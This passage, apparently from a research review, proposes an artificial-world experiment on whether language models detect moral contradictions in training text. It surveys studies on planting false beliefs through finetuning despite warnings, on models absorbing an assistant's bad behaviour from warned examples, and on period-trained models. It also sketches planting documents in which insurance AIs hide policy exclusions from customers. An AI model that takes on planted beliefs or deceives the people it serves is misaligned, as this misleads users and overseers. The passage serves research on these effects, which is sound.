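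The researchers tested this with 26 questions, and another model graded the answers. One question concerns the Klyr, an invented crustacean-like creature that lives on deep-sea vents and signals with pulses of light. A biologist wants to bring dozens back to the laboratory and asks what to consider. A good answer is cautious because the Klyr might be able to suffer.

They also tested compassion towards humans, whom the animal documents never discussed. The model trained on those documents scored higher than a control model trained on similar documents about urban density (*p* = 0.007). The difference remained after further training on unrelated conversations (*p* = 0.009).

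This is encouraging evidence that a value can spread to new beings. But Llama had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing about suffering, so the documents may only have made it more likely to express a concern it had already learned. The scores on the 26 questions also combine the Klyr with farm animals and wildlife, so they don't separately measure transfer to invented species.

The study also compared documents with questions and answers on similar themes. Both models then learned from unrelated examples.

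| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 examples, although the paper lists robustness to later training among its contributions. The comparison was unfair from the start because the documents supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens. The second model gained about 11 points from examples unrelated to animals, which suggests that the score partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

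The researchers point out that the planted values in *Alignment Pretraining* survived later training much better. They suspect that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model already trained to hold conversations. That is a further reason to make newly trained models the main Velm experiment. It would also be wise to repeat the recall questions after reasoning training, in case 20,000 problems about tolls and recipes have weakened the model's recall of what it was taught about pain.

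The compassion study plants a value implicitly and tests whether the model applies it to unfamiliar beings. It uses one model size, and nobody in its documents breaks the principle they promote.

### Describing a practice in order to condemn it

In the dissent world, 100 documents describe Velm sales and condemn them. Experiments with false claims suggest that a language model, unlike a human reader, might not remember the condemnation along with the sale.

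*Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum and colleagues, had already found that models came to believe planted claims even when each document opened with a notice that the document was false. The notices reduced belief only for egregious claims. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but they apparently made little use of this ability during training.

Later experiments used much longer warnings and named the effect negation neglect. The researchers invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents reporting each claim as true and added several sentences before and after each document saying the story was fabricated. They then further trained the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on these texts. Its rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% it reached without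 any warnings. When it had the same documents in its prompt, the rate was only 15.3%.

Belief depended heavily on wording. It averaged 39.9% when the warnings also gave the true story. When the sentences themselves contained the denial, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", it fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

A further experiment helps explain this and bears directly on structural limits. The researchers trained a smaller model on documents with warnings about a false claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption. The model learned to deny the claim when asked, and it predicted the documents as well as a model that believed the claim, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. When the researchers removed the 150 questions and continued training, belief in the eruption quickly returned. The training objective did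 not reward or prevent the false belief, and the model drifted toward it.

Calling an act wrong is different from calling a claim false. A document that condemns a Velm sale doesn't deny that the sale took place, and a model should learn that it did. The danger is that the model learns about the sale but not that it was wrong. The researchers tested something similar by training models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the bad behaviour about as often as it did without the warnings. Not all the other models reacted this way, so the effect is less certain for conduct than for facts.

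This implies that when a corpus both describes and condemns a practice, the number of condemnations is a poor guide to their effect. If an editor's note calls the following pages a shameful record and an ordinary auction notice comes next, a model may learn little except that another auction took place. A model is much more likely to learn the verdict from "No merchant may sell a Velm, because it feels pain", which puts the verdict in the same sentence as the practice. Before concluding that a model can ignore a small number of dissenters, the designer should build the dissent world twice, once with 100 condemnations in separate notes and once with 100 in the same sentence as the practice.

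The speaker may also matter. In informal experiments posted on LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They believed the document significantly less when its introduction named a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject the claim. A condemnation from a chief jurist might therefore influence a model more than one from an anonymous editor.

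*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* seems to contradict these findings, because its comments were also separate from the harmful text but still shaped the model's values. Possibly a model learns both the text and the comment, and which one it expresses depends on the voice in which it answers. The constitution tests addressed the speaker who had written the comments, while the questions about Ed Sheeran addressed no particular speaker. The scale also differed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used 51 million comments throughout pretraining, while the Ed Sheeran work used a short period of extra training on a single claim. Nobody has run the comparison needed to explain the different results.

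### Rewarding arguments about conflicting duties

Rewards offer another way to shape a model's moral answers. The Google DeepMind researchers behind *Consistency Is Not Validity* began with real conflicts, which they took from four classic novels. For each one, a language model wrote the situation *P* and the two duties *D*₁ and *D*₂ as logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, then had to confirm that

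- *P* and *D*₁ are compatible,
- *P* and *D*₂ are compatible,
- *P*, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are not.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The Velm designer could use this check. Let *L* be the law on pain, *F* the finding that Velm feel pain and *T* the rule that merchants may sell Velm. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. For instance, *F* and *T* are compatible if the law does not cover Velm. Passing this test would confirm that a model needs all three kinds of book to find the contradiction. In the worlds with no exception or a justified one, the solver should find all the statements compatible.

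A version of Gemma-4 that the researchers call 4B argued each dilemma from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories. It wrote eight answers at a time, then compared every pair in both orders and judged which answer was better argued. Training made the winning answers more likely, but nothing checked whether the model's verdicts on the dilemmas were right or agreed with one another.

| Test on new material | Before | After |
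|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model kept its verdict when the options were swapped, but it was no better at resisting the narrator's influence and slightly worse at questioning the user's assumptions. This is not a resolution by the definition used for the Velm, because the model's position changes with the person asking. If a merchant and a jurist each described the same sale, the model could firmly support both of them.

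Four carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model more consistent than the training did, with verdicts changing in only 2.1% of cases. Even with four randomly chosen examples, verdicts changed in only 4.3%. The model evidently had the ability already, which is what the elicitation check is meant to detect. With the carefully chosen examples, the model also sided with the narrator less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. A rise in consistency after reasoning training would therefore not be enough to show that a Velm model's moral judgement had improved.

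The study also compares two model sizes. As judges of human-written arguments, the 4B model and a 31B version agreed with human raters about equally often when they reached a decision (78.5% and 80.4%). But the 4B model failed to reach a stable decision on 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the 31B model. The larger model was therefore more consistent but barely more accurate. The comparison covers only two models, on a task that has little to do with detecting moral conflicts, but it shows why the Velm test scores consistency and accuracy separately.

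The study's main contribution to the full design is its formal check on the conflict. Its prompts state both duties, so the model never has to find the conflict itself. The solver also cannot determine which duty should prevail. The researchers trained one size of model, with one training run for each version of the method.

### Rewarding one moral theory

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, specified the right answers themselves. They took 680 dilemmas on which human raters had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian (who asks which action does the most good), as a deontologist (who asks which action is their duty) and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good person would do), choosing an action each time. The choices differed on 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and 50 others to test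 it.

They trained a separate copy for each theory. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action its theory favoured, lost 1 for the other action and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more for using the theory's typical vocabulary. The test prompts named no theory.

| Rewarded theory | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
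| Utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Rewarding virtue ethics brought no improvement over the starting model.

These scores exaggerate the differences. If *s_f* is the rate at which a copy's choices agree with the theory *f*, its score is

exp(*s_f*/*τ*) / Σ*_g* exp(*s_g*/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all three theories and *τ* is a constant that controls how far the formula stretches small gaps. With *τ* at 0.1 (an assumed value), agreement rates of 50%, 50% and 60% become scores of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, close to those of the untrained model. The utilitarian copy would then have agreed with its own theory roughly 40 points more often than with the other two. That is still a large change after training on 119 cases. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which flatters the results. The deontological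 copy peaked halfway through and then got worse.

The study includes reasoning training and a test on new cases, but the new cases come from the same collection as the training cases. As with the novels, each prompt lays out the choice, and the study uses only one model size.

It does support one prediction about underdetermined values. Copies of one model trained on the same dilemmas learned to give different answers because the rewards favoured different theories. This is another reason to keep verdicts about who may sell what out of the Velm reasoning problems.

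### Planting two values that conflict

Researchers could use the tools from these studies to plant a hidden conflict without building a whole society. They could write some documents in which AI systems hold the principle that they never deceive the people they serve, and others in which AI systems that sell insurance routinely hide policy exclusions, without mentioning the conflict in any document. In a matched control set, the insurance systems would disclose everything.

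The late-training results suggest that about 500 million tokens would be enough to affect an existing model's answers. The researchers could then ask models of several sizes, before and after reasoning training, whether an honest system may sell insurance this way. As with the Velm, an existing model's failure would be more informative than its success, if the model could spot the conflict when both passages were in its prompt.

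## Observations of models trained on historical text and on the modern web

Researchers can use text from a real society instead of writing an artificial world. Several groups have trained language models only on text printed before a chosen year, so anyone can now ask a model trained on pre-1930 text about race, punishment or married women's work. The answers show what a model absorbs from a society that often broke its own principles, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the model could have noticed those contradictions.

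### Models that have read only old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest model discussed here. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court rulings. Its developers also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation.

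In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library. The three Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* are far smaller, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, and were all trained on the same 6.7 billion tokens, mostly from newspapers and magazines.

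| Model | Parameters | Old text (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Known text from after the cutoff | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | Details of the Second World War and the United Nations | Period manuals, then two Claude models as judge and conversation partner |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 7.5 | The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Answers made only from words in a period passage |
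| Largest Polish model | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 19 | 0.04% to 0.38% of the text | None |

Despite these leaks, the models' outputs mostly fit the periods of their training text. When prompted for the year Poland joined the European Union, the largest Polish model gave 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

### What they answer to moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement of a period model's moral attitudes. They turned 12 questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Talkie and GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model, each completed every sentence 25 times with a judgement and a reason. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. For example, Talkie's chosen answer on marriage between people of different races was that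 it is "unsuccessful".

The researchers picked contested questions, some of them because public opinion had changed a lot, so 10 out of 12 exaggerates how much the models differ on morality in general. They also compared talkie with the earliest available polls on eight of the questions. Its answers matched the majority view on five, compared with the four expected from guessing. The polls date from 1936 or later, so they're a poor record of opinion before 1931.

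The same study includes an informal observation that is closer to the Velm case. In the main experiment, 121 people talked with talkie, and many asked it about the rights of women and racial minorities. They often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this when it judged particular groups. This resembles a model that recites the law on pain and also quotes the price of a Velm. But Yakura and colleagues don't report how often this happened or what talkie replied, and the participants noticed the conflict themselves.

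Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", the Polish model with 107 million parameters produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The Polish model with 349 million parameters wrote a dry demographic survey whose figures contradict each other. One sample from each model is not enough to measure prejudice, and the prompt itself raised the subject, so the difference does not show that the larger model is less prejudiced.

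The larger model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts, almost the same as the smaller model's 12.8%. The researcher read 32 of the 320 continuations that mentioned a group and judged 3 of them prejudiced, which is too few for a useful estimate. Five AI judges applied the same written criterion to nearly the whole set, and the share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. The result of a Velm experiment scored by a single AI judge could therefore depend heavily on which judge was used.

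These three models differ only in size, since they share the same text, number of training steps and random seed. That makes them well suited to testing whether prejudice changes with size, but the hand reading covered only the largest. The models are public, so somebody could make this comparison with little effort.

Luo and colleagues focus on TypewriterLM's language understanding, instruction following and knowledge of historical events. They warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model, and that such leakage is hard to detect because someone has to elicit and judge specific answers.

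### An experiment with astronomy before Copernicus

None of these projects tests whether a model can reach a conclusion that its sources never state. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) tests this using the motion of the Earth. Before Copernicus, nearly all European astronomers placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the heavens. Their books also record that planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which is easier to explain if the Earth moves too.

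De Bernardis first trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 general works from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. He left out works on astronomy and science, and used a keyword filter to remove passages about Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. He then trained the model further on a mixture of four-fifths ancient and medieval astronomy (including Ptolemy, Aristotle and Sacrobosco) and one-fifth general text. The same filter removed modern translators' notes.

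Both versions of the model completed each of 112 sentence openings 15 times. One opening began "When the wandering stars appear at times to go backward against the firmament". An AI judge labelled the 1,680 completions from each version.

| Label | Before the astronomy books | After the astronomy books |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
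| Favours a motionless or central Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Discusses astronomy without a stable position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, but never as part of a stable account. In one completion, "the whole earth moves on its axis" follows a muddled passage about Saturn retiring to the north in Leo. About 94% of the completions were only partly coherent. The astronomy books made the model's writing more cautious, like the scholars' own, but did not make it assert a motionless Earth more firmly. The share of completions with phrases like "it seems" or "according to" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%.

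De Bernardis assumes that the filter had removed the idea of a moving Earth, and suggests that the model recombined patterns from other text. The assumption is doubtful because only the second batch of books was pre-Copernican. The general books included fairly recent ones whose authors took a turning Earth for granted, and a list of keywords won't catch every way of saying that the Earth moves. The model also mentioned a moving Earth more often before it was trained on any of the old astronomers, as one would expect if the idea came from the general books.

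The old astronomers could also have supplied the idea. Aristotle's *On the Heavens* and Ptolemy's *Almagest* both argue against people who thought the Earth moves. If the filter missed those passages, the corpus contained the dissenting view, and the model may have repeated it.

Even so, this is the closest factual counterpart to the Velm experiment. Nearly all the writers accept one account, their books contain observations that favour another, and the tester checks whether the model reaches the second account without help. But this is much harder than the single inference the Velm question requires, because Ptolemy's system doesn't contradict itself and predicts the planets fairly well. To prefer a moving Earth, a model would have to work out a rival system and compare the two.

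The model was also far too small, and trained on far too little text, for its failure to be much evidence of a structural limit. De Bernardis puts the training text at about 30 million tokens, or 0.3 tokens per parameter. In the crossed grid for the Velm, even the largest model trained on the smallest corpus gets 1.3. A model that drifts off its subject within three sentences can't keep to a theory, whether or not it also has a structural limit. The experiment trained only one size of model from scratch, so it can't show whether a larger one would do better, and De Bernardis leaves that question open.

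### Old text on top of a modern model

In a second experiment, De Bernardis further trained Qwen2.5-7B, an existing 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned modern astronomy, on the same astronomy books. The share of completions that explained the heavens in premodern terms, with spheres and epicycles, rose from about a third to 65%. The share favouring a central or motionless Earth rose from 8.2% to 15.9%.

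Almost all completions of the second kind were also of the first kind, so

P(central Earth) ≈ P(central Earth | premodern terms) × P(premodern terms).

The first factor barely changed, from 24.3% to 23.5%, so the model favoured a central Earth more often because it wrote in premodern terms more often. Among the completions in premodern terms, however, the share in which the Earth moves fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, and the share without a clear position rose by most of that difference.

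The same could happen with the Velm. An existing model trained further on the merchants' books might approve of more sales only because it writes like a merchant more often. Testers should therefore label the style of each answer and compare approval rates within each style.

*ProgressGym*, an earlier attempt to study moral change with period models, also began with modern models. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, its researchers continued pretraining the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on text from that century. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using conversations that GPT-4 had selected as timeless and free of moral preferences. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of their centuries. One of the project's tests is whether a training method given only earlier values can move a model towards later ones.

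That is a sensible use of the series, which has two model sizes per century, more than most projects offer. But Llama 3 was first trained on the modern web, so if the eighteenth-century model condemned slavery, it might only be repeating modern text.

### What these observations cannot separate

If talkie does endorse equality and then rank races, as the participants noticed, the cause could be a capacity limit, a structural limit, or several features of the training unrelated to either.

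Talkie and TypewriterLM differ in both size and amount of training text, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. They also differ in recall, which Luo and colleagues tested by asking about well-known events from before each model's cutoff. The conversational version of talkie gave a correct account with the right year for 34.5% of the events, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. A model that recalls so few events may not have retained the principle its answers appear to violate.

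Even this gap depends on the later training, without which talkie scored only 2.9%. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect when it scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer. On questions of knowledge and inference drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930, talkie fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after the same kind of training.

The later training may also have introduced modern values. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier version answered in lists after this stage. It is unclear how far this training affects the moral measurements, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they used as instruction-tuned in one passage and as having no instruction tuning in another. TypewriterLM's restricted vocabulary is a better safeguard, but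 an AI judge still chose which of its training examples to keep, and that selection can also introduce values.

Damaged training text can make a model look structurally limited. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. In a sample of 20 Polish passages, 9 were beyond repair, some because the scanning software had run two newspaper columns together line by line. Such errors break up arguments and put unrelated statements side by side. If a model never learned to follow an argument because of this damage, its score might stay flat even as the model was made larger.

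Leaks of later text and dissent from within the period have the opposite effect, because they can make a model look more perceptive than it is. TypewriterLM learned of the Civil Rights Act because the library had dated some long-running journals by their first year. If the model condemned racial discrimination, its makers would first have to rule out those volumes as the source. Dissent is harder to remove because it is a legitimate part of the period's text. Talkie's 25 answers on euthanasia and on spanking children fell on both sides, which may only reflect a divided public.

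Underwood and colleagues tested talkie and its modern twin on filling gaps in period texts. Talkie scored 39.5% and the twin 18.2%. The two models have the same design and used the same amount of computation, so the difference must come from their training text. Yakura and colleagues suggest the twin as a better control than GPT-5.5 for future work. Asking talkie and its twin moral questions would show the effect of training text at one model size. The effect of size could be measured by asking all three Polish models, which share the same training text.

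Current chat models are no easier to interpret. Kasat and Singh, who reported moral decoupling in some of them, found that size had only a small effect on moral reasoning. In August 2026, researchers reported that chat models are inconsistent even within one moral framework. Both results are some evidence against the idea that increasing size alone will make models morally consistent. However, chat models of different sizes usually also differ in their training text and later training. Later training can also hide what a model would otherwise answer. GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a side in 94 of its 300 first answers to the 12 poll questions, so Yakura and colleagues had to restrict it to two options.

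### Would a result from an artificial world hold for real text?

The Velm design avoids these problems by leaving out most features of real text, so even if its larger models never got better at detecting the conflict, larger versions of talkie might.

Real text could make detection harder, because it contains ready-made excuses, such as the defences of slavery, that the Velm books leave out. It could also make detection easier, because it contains critics and shows people accusing one another of hypocrisy on every subject, which is far better practice than the Velm books' few toll disputes. A flat score in the artificial world might therefore reflect poor training text, and a score that rises there might not visibly rise with real text, where excuses and scanning errors could hide the effect.

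Designers can narrow the gap by making the Velm books more like real text one step at a time. They could add misread letters and scrambled columns at the rates found in the Polish sample, then let some merchants hire Velm, then add treatises defending the trade. If they retrained every size of model after each step and the result changed at one of them, they would know which feature of real text matters. Krestnikov's altered Wikipedia paragraphs already suggest that models treat coherent errors in real prose much as they do in artificial problems.

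The designers can also plant documents about the Velm in real old text. Renting the computing power to train all three Polish models cost about $104, so repeating those runs with a few thousand planted documents would be affordable. The language, scanning errors and moral outlook would be real, and the designers would still know exactly where the contradiction was. Since old books also contain arguments against selling people, the control worlds would be needed here too, especially the one without an exception and the one that moves the exception to the Orrin.

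Neither check shows that a model can find a contradiction in a real society. Testing this requires conflicts whose first printed objections historians can date. Testers could train one model on text that stops shortly before the first objection and another on text that stops some years after it. Yakura and colleagues propose a similar series of models, with cutoffs spread from 1900 to 2000, though for experiments on people. If the earlier model reports the conflict and a search of its training text finds no overlooked objection, the model probably inferred the conflict itself. The testers would have to choose the conflicts before seeing any answers, or they might keep only the ones the model caught.

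The artificial and historical models should also get the same kind of later training. TypewriterLM's method would suit both, because it takes every answer from the model's own corpus. Testers should ask models to recognise good rulings as well as write them. Underwood and colleagues found that models with reasoning training can usually recognise their own weak answers as wrong in a multiple-choice question. A historical model might likewise write a bad ruling about a sale but prefer a better one when shown both. If the Velm models only wrote rulings and the historical models only chose between them, the scores would not be comparable.

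The Velm grid would yield estimates of how much detection changes with model size, the amount of text and each added dissenter. The most stringent check would be to use these estimates to predict the scores of a set of historical models, and to publish the predictions before testing. If the predictions held for the models' default answers but failed for detection, the artificial world would be a good guide to what models repeat but not to what they detect.
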